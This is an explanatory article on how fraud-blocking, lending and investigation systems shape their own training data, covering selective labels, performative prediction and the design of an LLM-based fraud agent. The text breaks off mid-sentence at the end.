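# Feedback loops when AI agents both police and shape the data they learn from

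## How does a system that blocks payments or refuses loans make its own training data?

Banks, card processors, online marketplaces and lenders use statistical models to decide which payments to let through and which applicants to lend to. A model uses the facts on file about a case, such as the amount and device for a payment or the applicant's income and past debts for a loan, to estimate the chance that the payment is fraudulent or that the borrower will default. If this estimate, called a score, is too high, the system blocks the payment or refuses the loan. The operator fits the model to past cases with known outcomes and refits it periodically because fraud and the economy change.

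The past cases used for training are not a neutral sample, because an earlier version of the system or a human officer decided each one. A blocked payment also has no outcome to record. In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions determine the data its next version learns from. Credit statisticians have worked for decades on the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The problem becomes more serious when one system does the scoring, deciding and updating.

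A *monitoring agent* is an AI system that judges cases, acts on them without waiting for a person, and updates its model, rules or memory from the results. The term excludes models that only sort cases into a queue for an analyst and models that block payments but never change. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitoring agent from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model rates the risk of each payment it reviews from 1 to 5 before the money settles, and the system blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Each week a second language model reviews past errors and proposes new rules, which an ordinary program checks against recorded outcomes before they take effect. The design was tested on a replay of nine weeks of production payments, not in live operation.

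### One card payment

When someone types a card number into an online checkout, the industry calls the steps that follow merchant processing. The booklet *Merchant Processing*, part of the Comptroller's Handbook for US bank examiners, lists them: the processor gathers the sales information from the merchant, obtains authorization, collects the funds from the bank that issued the card and reimburses the merchant.

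*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two fraud checks at eBay, one before the payment authorization request and one after it. The second check handles only payments that passed the first. A block at either check, or a refusal by the issuing bank in between, stops the payment. eBay keeps the payment's features and score but never finds out whether the cardholder or a thief attempted it.

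A payment that clears both checks goes on to settlement, when the money moves. If a thief made the payment, the cardholder may spot it on a statement and dispute it, and the issuing bank can then take the money back from the merchant. This reversal, called a *chargeback*, supplies the label "fraud". The label can take a while to arrive. *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, ServiceNow's documentation for a dispute-handling product, gives a limit of 120 calendar days for every category of fraud dispute. Disputes also do not always stand. Visa's *Other Fraud* guidance describes how merchants can answer one, for instance with a letter from the cardholder withdrawing it.

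A payment is labelled "legitimate" if no chargeback had arrived by the day someone compiled the data, so the label covers some frauds that the cardholder never noticed or reported. The *label delay* is the time between a decision and a reliable record of its outcome. Qu and colleagues tested their system on payments from April to July 2026, using chargebacks as they stood on 1 September. If Visa's limit runs from the payment date and applied to all these payments, cardholders could still have disputed anything bought after early May, so some of the July "legitimate" labels were provisional.

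The operator then labels the settled payments using chargeback records and trains a new model on them, which starts blocking payments as well. Qu and colleagues' training data for February 2026 contained about 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. An ordinary fraud model would have used only the approved payments. These figures describe the training mix, not the share of eBay's traffic that gets blocked.

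### One loan application

A loan follows the same course more slowly. The applicant fills in a form, the lender adds a credit bureau's record, and a scoring model, which the industry calls a *scorecard*, estimates the risk of default. The lender waits months or years to see whether an approved borrower repays, but it gets no repayment record for an applicant it refuses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that early repayment also cuts the record short, because the lender never sees how the borrower would have coped with the rest of the term.

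A lender can lack outcomes for most of its applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. The bank's own lending gave it only 169 examples of default, and the 5,780 other applications had no outcome. The paper also uses data from Lending Club, an American lending platform that published its declined applications along with its funded loans. In 2014 it received 1,839,397 applications and funded 223,102, about 12%. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. Any prediction about those applicants is an extrapolation from people with better scores.

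Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe the cycle as a procedure. The decision-maker publishes a model, and the population then produces cases, each with features and an outcome. The decision-maker uses the features to compute a score for each case, and sees the outcome only if the score clears a threshold. It then trains the next model on what it has seen.

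### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as an example. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or stays in jail. To find out whether the judge predicts well, or whether an algorithm would predict better, researchers need to know which defendants fail to return to court, but they can observe this only for defendants the judge released.

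Some notation helps. Let *X* stand for the features in the file, such as age and past arrests, which the judge and the algorithm both have. Let *Z* stand for whatever the judge alone perceives, for instance the defendant's manner in the courtroom. Let *A* = 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and *Y* = 1 if the defendant, once released, would fail to appear. The data then contain *X* and *A* for everybody, *Y* only where *A* = 1, and *Z* for nobody. (Lakkaraju and colleagues' way of comparing judge and algorithm all the same, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.)

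In lending and payments, *A* = 1 means the case went through and *Y* = 1 means default or fraud. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for cases where an earlier decision let the case through or led to an investigation. A *censored outcome* is the unobserved result that a blocked or refused case would have had if it had gone through.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its microloan decisions, which human loan officers had made until then. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. If the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. A lender in that position can learn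 from its records how to refuse more people, but not how to refuse fewer.

A lender cannot learn whether refused applicants would have repaid by collecting more records of approved loans. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a small example that also applies to lending. Suppose a lender approves a quarter of its applicants, all of whom look alike on paper, and half of those approved default. One model predicts that everybody repays, and another predicts that everybody defaults. Each is wrong about half the approved loans. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the optimistic model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the pessimistic one about 87.5%. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The lender's records are the same in both cases, however many years it keeps them. (Mansouri uses the average loss over the worse half of cases, which gives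 25% and 100% instead.) The example is extreme because it puts no limit on how refused applicants might differ from approved ones. Narrowing the range of possible errors requires an assumption about that difference.

### Why the outcomes are missing

The usual assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*, a misleading name, since nobody drew lots. It means that the recorded features fully explain which outcomes are missing:

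P(*A* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*A* = 1 | *X*)

Kozodoi and colleagues describe a lender that always follows its scorecard and uses no other information. Among applicants with the same features, those it refuses would default at the same rate as those it approves. This holds even if the scorecard has changed over the years, as long as the lender documented every change.

The *propensity* of a case is the probability, given what was known about it, that it went through and its outcome could be observed. Under a strict cut-off, a particular concern with automated systems, the propensity is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No refused applicant then has an approved counterpart with the same features, so the equality of default rates, though true, doesn't help the lender estimate defaults below the cut-off. Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*, which requires every relevant kind of case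 to have some chance of being observed. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a logistic regression needs no correction when outcomes are missing at random. That holds if the curve it fits above the cut-off also has the right shape below it, but the lender cannot check this using the approved loans.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* when unrecorded factors tied to the outcome also affected the decision. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an officer who overrules a favourable score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment, an English court's order to pay a debt, and the data set has no column for such judgments. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants have the same good score, but 200 of them have a judgment against them. Those 200 would default at a rate of 30% and the other 800 at 5%. The officer turns away the 200. The lender sees 40 defaults among 800 loans and concludes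 that this score means a 5% risk, which is right only for the applicants the officer approved. If the lender then lets the scorecard decide alone, all 1,000 get loans and 100 default, twice the predicted rate.

Kozodoi and colleagues add that the same problem can arise without a loan officer, when an old scorecard used a feature that the lender is no longer allowed to use, perhaps because of a new privacy rule. The lender's past decisions still reflect that feature after it is removed from the data.

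A lender can rarely tell from its own data which of the two situations it is in, because the answer depends on unrecorded features or unobserved outcomes. Lenders can assign likely outcomes to refused applicants using methods known as *reject inference*. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when outcomes are missing not at random, these methods rest entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

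If the German bank judged applicants only by the 13 characteristics it recorded, the outcomes of those it declined are missing at random, even if its refusals closely track default. Bücker calls these outcomes nonignorable (that is, not missing at random) "by construction", because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, but that reason alone is not enough. He does estimate that acceptance depended on creditworthiness beyond those characteristics, though he also shows that the data don't allow a precise estimate of this dependence.

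### What a test on approved cases measures

Operators grade a fraud model by two numbers. *Precision* is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent. *Recall* is the share of all fraudulent payments that the model flags. With TP for frauds flagged, FP for legitimate payments flagged and FN for frauds missed:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision and recall are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. A system that flags every payment has 100% recall, and one that flags only the most blatant case probably has 100% precision. Calculating either measure requires the true outcome of every flagged payment, and recall also requires the total number of frauds. A test set of approved payments provides neither for the full stream of payments.

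Suppose 400 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The existing system blocks 500 payments, of which 300 are fraudulent and 200 are legitimate. The 200 legitimate ones are *false blocks*, a term that also covers refused loan applicants who would have repaid. The operator now compares two candidate models on the 9,500 approved payments.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged among approved payments | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
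| Legitimate payments flagged among approved payments | 140 of 9,400 | 140 of 9,400 |
| **Precision and recall in the test** | **30% and 60%** | **30% and 60%** |
| Frauds flagged among blocked payments | 280 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Legitimate payments flagged among blocked payments | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| **Precision and recall on all payments** | **57% and 85%** | **27% and 30%** |

The test cannot distinguish the models, yet Model B would fail badly in use because it lets through most of the fraud that the old system was stopping. A model fitted only to approved payments is at real risk of this, because fraud patterns that the old system reliably blocks almost disappear from the training data.

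Testing a model only on approved applicants or payments can overstate or understate its performance, depending on the circumstances. Kozodoi and colleagues expect it to overstate performance, because accepted applicants are those the scorecard rated least risky and so don't represent everyone the model will have to assess. But the test can also understate precision, because fraud is rarer among approved payments, which makes a flag more likely to be wrong.

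Missing labels also limit published results. Qu and colleagues report that at 80% recall their new policy reaches a precision of 55.15%, compared with 47.09% for eBay's production score, with each payment weighted by its dollar value. But chargeback labels exist only for payments that the older system let through, so the comparison covers only those. The new policy was meant to learn from blocked payments as well, and the figures don't show whether it does better or worse on them.

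### Errors that surface and errors that stay hidden

A missed fraud usually comes to light because the cardholder complains, and the resulting chargeback gives the operator a record of the mistake, with its date and amount. A bad loan shows up as missed instalments. But when the system blocks a legitimate payment, there is no such record of the mistake. The customer tries another card or another shop, and the operator's records show a blocked payment with a high fraud score, just as they would for a blocked fraud. Some customers call to complain, but they rarely have to, and no process like the chargeback turns their complaints into labels.

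Tan and colleagues built their system around this difference. The weekly review uses evidence only from payments that the system allowed. These include missed frauds, which the review can examine directly to propose rules that catch more like them. Proposals to let more payments through rely on indirect evidence, because the review has to estimate what blocked payments were like from allowed payments one risk level lower.

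In D'Amour's lending case, the visible errors are loans that go bad, which lose the lender money, while the invisible errors harm applicants who were refused but would have repaid. An operator who looks only at recorded losses will therefore see reasons to block more and hardly any to block less.

Systems that investigate instead of blocking get their labels differently. When a tax authority audits a suspicious return, or a bank examines a suspicious account for money laundering, the investigation produces a label. Cases that nobody investigates get no label. Investigators therefore discover false alarms, but missed offences stay hidden because, for example, a laundered payment has no cardholder to dispute it.

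Investigation data also often record unexamined cases as innocent. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the same defect in medicine, where tested patients get their true label but untested patients are always recorded as healthy. Suppose two groups of accounts have the same true rate of laundering, 10%, and a bank examines half of one group and a tenth of the other, picked without regard to guilt. The records will show rates of 5% and 1%, and a model fitted to them will send investigators back to the group they already examined more. This defect is harder to spot than the missing label left by a blocked payment, because an unexamined account looks the same in the records as one that was investigated and cleared.

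### Three ways of shaping the data

The system would hide outcomes in the way described so far even if no applicant or thief changed their behavior in response.

A system also shapes its data by changing how people behave. *Performative prediction* occurs when using a model changes the population it predicts. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish two cases in lending. Applicants may change the features the lender sees in order to get approved, without becoming more likely to repay. The link between features and repayment then shifts, and the old model's predictions for new applicants become less accurate. Or applicants may actually improve their finances, in which case the mix of features changes but the same features still indicate the same chance of repayment. Fraudsters who probe for whatever gets through are deliberately doing the first. *Adversarial drift* is change in the data caused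 by people adapting their behaviour to the system's decisions.

Finally, the system can write labels or rules itself. In Qu and colleagues' method, a language model writes the *reward function*, the code that scores the blocking policy's decisions during training. For approved payments, the code uses the chargeback record. Blocked payments, which make up about two thirds of the training data, have no such record, so the code relies mainly on the newest risk model's score. It rewards blocking a payment if the score is above a threshold and letting it pass if the score is below. The threshold is 0.70 for low-risk groups of buyers and 0.45 for the riskiest. For blocked payments, the policy therefore learns to agree with the risk model instead of learning from actual outcomes.

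Tan and colleagues ran into a further problem with rules that a system writes for itself. Before a new blocking rule takes effect, the review can test it on payments that went through. Once the rule is in force, it blocks every payment that matches it, so the system no longer sees the outcomes that would show whether the rule is still good.

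## When does retraining on its own decisions lock in an error?

When refusals hide outcomes, retraining can make a model's mistake worse rather than correct it. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A lender that refuses nine in ten good applicants

The lender records each applicant as one of two types, *x* = 1 or *x* = −1. Nine in ten have *x* = −1, and all applicants would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to a maximum of, say, 3. The model gives each applicant a score of θ*x* and predicts that their chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)). The lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0, which means a predicted chance of at least 50%.

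Suppose θ starts at 0.5. Applicants with *x* = −1 then have a 38% predicted chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them, and they make up nine in ten applicants. The others, with *x* = 1, get loans and repay. To retrain, the lender picks the θ with the smallest average loss on its records, where the loss for someone who repays is minus the logarithm of their predicted chance of repaying. The records contain only these borrowers, so a higher θ always fits them better, and the lender sets θ to its maximum.

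| | Starting model | Retrained on accepted applicants | Retrained on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of repayment, *x* = 1 | 62% | 95% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of repayment, *x* = −1 | 38% | 5% | 50% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Average loss, accepted applicants | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.92 | 2.75 | 0.69 |

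The loss the lender can measure falls by about 90%, while the loss over all applicants triples. Further rounds change nothing, because the lender again sees only people with *x* = 1 repaying. The result depends on the starting point, since a lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would accept everyone, see all the outcomes and stay at 0.

The example is this extreme because the model is so simple. It has one parameter and no constant term, so raising the prediction for one kind of applicant must lower it for the other. If everyone in the data repays, a richer model might predict that the refused applicants would too, but this would still be a guess.

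Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*. If a lender's current cut-off excludes a group of applicants who would repay often enough to be profitable, at least one of the cut-off rules that do best on the lender's own records still excludes that group. The lender can't rule out the mistake from those records, so whether the next model repeats it depends on how that model extrapolates.

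### Stable and optimal models

Retraining is more reliable when every outcome is observed, even if people react to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the standard analysis. It gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank still makes the loans, so it learns whether they default.

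Let *D*(θ) stand for the population as it behaves once model θ is in use. In *repeated risk minimisation*, the bank deploys a model, collects data from the population that results, and chooses as its next model the one with the smallest average loss ℓ on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with cases *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on how strongly people react to the model and on the shape of the loss. The sensitivity ε is the most the population can shift per unit of change in the model. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the average distance cases must move to turn one population into the other. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two models start a distance *d*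 apart, one round of retraining leaves them at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart.

If the ratio εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model to less than a thousandth of its initial value. With a ratio of 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Every new model is therefore wrong as soon as the bank deploys it, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

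When retraining settles on a model, that model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model has a smaller loss on the data this one produces. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged even when a better model exists. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

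Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers would repay with probability 70% and half with probability 30%. A prediction above 50% earns a borrower better terms, which raise the true probability by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A prediction below 50% lowers it by a fifth of the gap. The first model predicts 70% for the stronger half, and their repayment rate rises to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the repayment rate.

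A model that predicted 83.3% for the stronger half and 16.7% for the weaker half would have an average squared error of 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. Its probabilities would be off by almost seven points, since the actual rates would be 76.7% and 23.3%, but it would push outcomes further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The model is optimal only in prediction error, and the weaker borrowers would default more often than under the stable model.

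Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal.

### Why the guarantee does not cover refusals

A lender with a cut-off can't carry out repeated risk minimisation, because it has outcomes for only the accepted part of *D*(θₜ). In the example with two kinds of applicant, nobody reacts to the model, so ε is 0 and the convergence condition holds easily. One round of retraining on all the outcomes would take the lender to θ = 0, where it would stay, but retraining on only the accepted outcomes takes it to θ = 3, the farthest possible value from 0.

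The cut-off also breaks the smoothness that the theorem requires. At θ = 0 the lender has records of everyone, but at θ = 0.001 it has lost 90% of them. Turning the first set of records into the second means moving 90% of cases from *x* = −1 to *x* = 1, an average distance of 1.8 across all cases. Dividing that by the change of 0.001 in θ gives a sensitivity of 1,800, which grows without limit as the change in θ shrinks.

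Real applicants have a wide range of scores, so a small change in the model usually excludes only a few of them. Retraining may well settle then, but on a model that suits the accepted applicants. The theorem doesn't limit how far this model can be from one trained on outcomes for all applicants.

### Assuming the worst about refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender plan for the worst about the people it refuses. For each refused applicant it sets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the chance of repayment. If it knows nothing, these are 0 and 1. The applicant's expected loss is a straight-line function of the chance of repayment, so the worst case lies at one of the two limits. The method uses a smooth function that is never below this worst case:

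worst-case loss = ℓ(default) + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)), where Δ = ℓ(repay) − ℓ(default)

Here ℓ(repay) and ℓ(default) are the losses the model would incur if the applicant repaid or defaulted. For accepted applicants, the loss is the ordinary one, based on whether they repaid or defaulted.

For the two kinds of applicant, with limits of 0 and 1, the method moves θ to about 0.11 instead of 3. This is close to the correct value of 0, but nine in ten applicants still score just below the cut-off, so the lender still refuses them. If the lender knew that more than one in nine of them would repay, the method would give exactly 0 and everybody would get a loan. A nearly correct model can therefore still lead to the wrong decision for people near the cut-off, and narrower limits can change that decision.

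The formal guarantee is that, after many rounds, the lender's model lies within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. Here κ is the largest gap that one round can open between the worst-case update and the update with complete outcomes, and η = εβ/γ, which must be below 1. For a logistic scoring model, κ is at most a constant times the share of applicants refused times the average width of their limits. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the models stay within this range, but not that they stop changing.

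The lender can narrow the limits by comparing refused applicants with similar accepted ones. Suppose it knows that the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants one unit away repay 70% of the time, a refused applicant's chance must lie between 55% and 85%. Each round of lending can add new kinds of accepted applicants for comparison.

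Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender, using credit scores and repayment rates from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The lender retrained its model 400 times, each time with data on 100,000 applicants. After each round, credit scores rose for people more likely than not to repay and fell for everyone else. The lender's objective also included a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently on average. By the end, the average limits for refused applicants were 16% and 24%. The model was 0.212 away from the stable model of an identical lender with access to every outcome, and its loss was also close to that lender's.

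Training on accepted applicants alone ended farther from the stable model. Using the last three rounds of accepted applicants instead of just the latest changed almost nothing, which suggests that more records of the same kind don't help. A method that weights cases by their propensity to be accepted diverged, probably because a strict cut-off leaves refused applicants with no chance of acceptance. Being closer to the stable model did not always mean a lower loss: in runs where people reacted more strongly, Chang and Wiens's pseudo-label method matched the loss of the lender that saw every outcome, although its model was farther from the stable one.

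The weak point is the assumed 0.15, which the lender can't estimate from accepted applicants under a strict cut-off. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the figure from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The distance from the stable model rose to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001. The method seems to tolerate a rough estimate, but the lender must get it from expert knowledge or by approving some people it would otherwise refuse.

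### Dropping blocked cases or recording them as fraud

Operators usually deal with blocked cases more simply. Qu and colleagues write that essentially all supervised fraud models train on approved payments only. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, who worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, write instead in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) that it is common to record as fraud everything that earlier models blocked. Neither paper gives survey figures, so it isn't clear which practice is more widespread.

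Suppose 100 payments a month come from long-dormant accounts, 10 of them are fraudulent, and the system blocks all 100. If the operator drops blocked payments from the training data, the next model sees no payments of this kind and scores them based on similar ones. If it scores them too low, it lets them through, and the operator pays for 10 chargebacks, which provide the missing examples of fraud. If it keeps blocking them, 90 legitimate payments are still blocked each month.

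If the operator instead records the blocked payments as fraud, all 100 are labeled fraud in the training data. The next model blocks these payments with more confidence and gives higher scores to others that resemble them, so the mistake can spread. The operator's measured precision also improves, because each repeated false block counts as a fraud caught. A language-model agent that keeps its past blocks in memory as examples of fraud would run the same risk.

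Pombal and colleagues measured the damage on eight months of online applications to open accounts at a large retail bank. There were more than 500,000 applications, and about 1% were fraudulent. To imitate a bank that retrains monthly, the researchers trained the first model on three months of applications, tuned it on the fourth month and tested it on the fifth. They then moved everything forward by a month for each new round, with four rounds in all. From the second round on, the training and tuning labels treated every application flagged by an earlier model as fraud, even if it was legitimate.

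In each round, the researchers set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of legitimate applicants, a limit that banks commonly impose to avoid driving customers away. They then used the original labels to check the true rate. The share of legitimate older applicants the model would turn away rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last.

The 5% figure understates the true rate because honest applicants whom an earlier model flagged no longer count as legitimate. Each new model can then flag another 5% of those who remain. If every model flagged everyone its predecessors would have flagged, plus 5% of the rest, the share of honest applicants flagged would rise from 5% to 10%, 14% and 19% over four rounds. This rough calculation ignores changes in the applicants and differences between groups, but it shows how a bank could stay within its limit every month while refusing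 more and more honest people.

Pombal and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalize the apparent rates, but the true rates still tended to drift apart. Discarding the oldest training data seemed to bring the apparent and true rates closer together but widened the gap between the groups.

The experiment did not include a bank that drops its blocked applications, so it doesn't establish which practice is worse. The mechanism is a reason to prefer dropping them unless something other than the model's score confirms the fraud, such as a cardholder reporting a stolen card. An error may persist when blocked cases are dropped, but recording them as fraud adds a wrong label to the data for every false block. Dropped cases usually disappear from the test data too, so tests miss any errors the model makes on them. For instance, the benchmark of Tan and colleagues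 contains 16,140 payments and 813 frauds, all of which earlier checks had let through.

Qu and colleagues compared dropping blocked payments from the training data with their own method, which keeps them and uses a newer risk model's score in place of the missing label. Including the blocked payments raised precision by 4.74 percentage points at 80% recall, but at 90% recall the policy trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four test months. Neither result measures performance on blocked payments. Qu and colleagues warn that their method can pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked payments using information the newer model lacks.

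### The loop in investigations

Investigators get labels only where they look, which creates a different kind of loop. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this loop with a *Pólya urn*, a standard probability model. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day a police officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The same model could describe a bank whose investigators choose between two groups of accounts.

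When both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every proportion from 0 to 100% is equally likely in the long run. Which area looks more criminal depends on early chance, and later patrols reproduce the pattern. If the crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

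A bank that wanted only to catch as many launderers as possible might accept this, since B yields slightly more. But nearly all the laundering in its records would then come from B, when B's true share is 52%. The bank also wouldn't notice if laundering in A increased.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. They took the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379, and used public health data to estimate the true daily rates of drug use there at 3.69 and 2.82. Patrols allocated in proportion to these rates would go to the first district 56.7% of the time, but in the simulation they ended up going there 100% of the time.

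The correction is to discard some of what the officer finds. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. A hundred patrols would discover nine incidents in A and one in B, and on average 0.9 of each would remain. In general, if *p* is the share of patrols that go to A and λ is an area's crime rate, the expected additions per day are:

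A: *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*)  B: (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so the urn fills in proportion to the true rates. An operator could instead keep every incident and weight it by one over the chance of a visit, which has the same effect on average. Both methods require the operator to know that chance, and neither works for an area that nobody visits. Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 simulations of a year of patrols under PredPol, a commercial policing program. The share of patrols going to each district varied widely from run to run without the correction, but stayed near the right value with it.

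Reports from residents also help, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and residents report crime at the true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% than the 100% it gets without reports. They acknowledge that the assumption about residents is generous, since people report crime more readily in some areas than in others.

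### Evidence from real systems

Most of the evidence that these loops entrench errors comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues simulated the patrols, and Valdrighi and colleagues simulated the applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses an artificial lending market in which each applicant is represented only by a credit score from 1 to 10. Pombal and colleagues used real applications but constructed the sequence of models and refusals.

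In a working system at eBay, Qu and colleagues' instructions to the language model describe buyers returning after a long absence as "historically over-blocked", which hints at a locked-in error. The description is presumably the staff's judgement of the old system, but Qu and colleagues don't give a count of false blocks or say whether retraining made them more frequent.

Errors persist because outcomes are missing for the people a system refuses, and this also makes field evidence hard to collect. To show that a live system has entrenched a mistake, its operator would need those outcomes over several rounds of retraining. The simulations show that entrenchment can happen under plausible conditions and how it would work, but not how common or costly it is in banks and payment companies.

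### When a loop corrects itself

A lender that retrains on its own decisions tends to correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals, because it only sees whether approved applicants repay. If it approves too many people of some kind, it soon records their defaults, and the next model is stricter. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) bases a method on this asymmetry. Before deciding on an applicant, the lender retrains its model as if that applicant had already repaid, and it approves the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. When the lender has few similar cases, the assumed repayment usually leads to approval, but once enough similar borrowers have defaulted, their records outweigh it.

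In tests, this method was three to five times as likely to overturn a refusal for an applicant who would have repaid as for one who would have defaulted. It assumes that outcomes are known immediately, but a real lender could approve bad loans for months before the first defaults. In investigations, the asymmetry is reversed.

Learning theorists have calculated what one-sided feedback costs in a problem called *apple tasting*, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) cites a result by Helmbold and colleagues. Suppose a learner that saw every outcome would wrongly taste at most *M*₊ apples and wrongly discard at most *M*₋. A randomised version that sees only the apples it tastes can then keep its expected mistakes over *T* apples to:

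*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

If both limits are 10 and there are 10,000 apples, the bound rises from 20 mistakes to about 640. The share of apples the learner gets wrong still shrinks as *T* grows, because the learner sometimes tastes an apple it would otherwise have thrown away.

Overlap makes the same kind of correction possible in lending. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend rules that give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, so that no group disappears from the data for good. Under such rules, the lender knowingly approves some applicants with poor prospects. For example, the lending method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* accepted riskier applicants than a comparison method with access to every outcome, to keep its accepted and refused groups from becoming too different.

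Labels from outside the loop can also expose an error if the system's decisions don't determine which cases get labeled. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service collects such labels. Its operational audits target returns that look non-compliant, while its National Research Program audits a random sample designed to represent all taxpayers. The random audits can reveal evasion in returns the agency would never have targeted. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and pass over areas where the agency already knows it will find evasion.

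## What changes when a language-model agent reviews cases and rewrites its own rules?

An agent built on a language model, like an ordinary classifier, never sees the outcome of a payment it blocks, so it learns only from the rest. Plain retraining can already move a model away from the truth, as in the example of the lender with two kinds of applicant. An operator retrains a classifier by refitting its parameters to thousands of labelled cases, but an agent can read a handful of cases, write down a lesson or a rule, and apply it to the next payment. It can also grade its own decisions, or leave the grading to another language model that makes similar mistakes.

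### How SR-Fraud decides and learns

SR-Fraud, the system that Tan and colleagues built from Coinbase's payment data, separates deciding from learning. The decision agent is a language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier cases. For each payment, it receives the transaction's details, up to 15 of the user's most recent transactions, and a summary of how fast and how often the user has been paying. It answers with one line giving a risk level from 1 to 5. If the surrounding program can't read the answer, the payment goes through.

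The rules that the system writes for itself can change only the decisions next to the cut-off. An escalation rule turns a level 3 into a block, and a release rule turns a level 4 into an approval. The system blocks a payment if:

(level ≥ 4, or level = 3 and an escalation rule matches) and not (level = 4 and the release rule matches)

The rules don't affect decisions on payments that the decision agent rates 1, 2 or 5. This limits the damage a bad rule can do, but it also means that no rule can catch a fraud rated 1 or 2.

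The reflection agent, the language model that does the weekly review, suggests only parts of rules, such as an amount threshold or a feature of the account. An ordinary program combines each amount threshold with one or two of the other features and tests every combination. The replay withheld outcomes for two weekly cycles to imitate the wait for chargebacks, so the rules for week 8 could use outcomes only up to week 6.

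With thousands of combinations to test, some will look good by luck. The program therefore uses a *Wilson bound*, a cautious estimate of a proportion that allows for small samples. If a rule would newly block *n* payments and a share *p* of them were fraudulent, the lower bound is:

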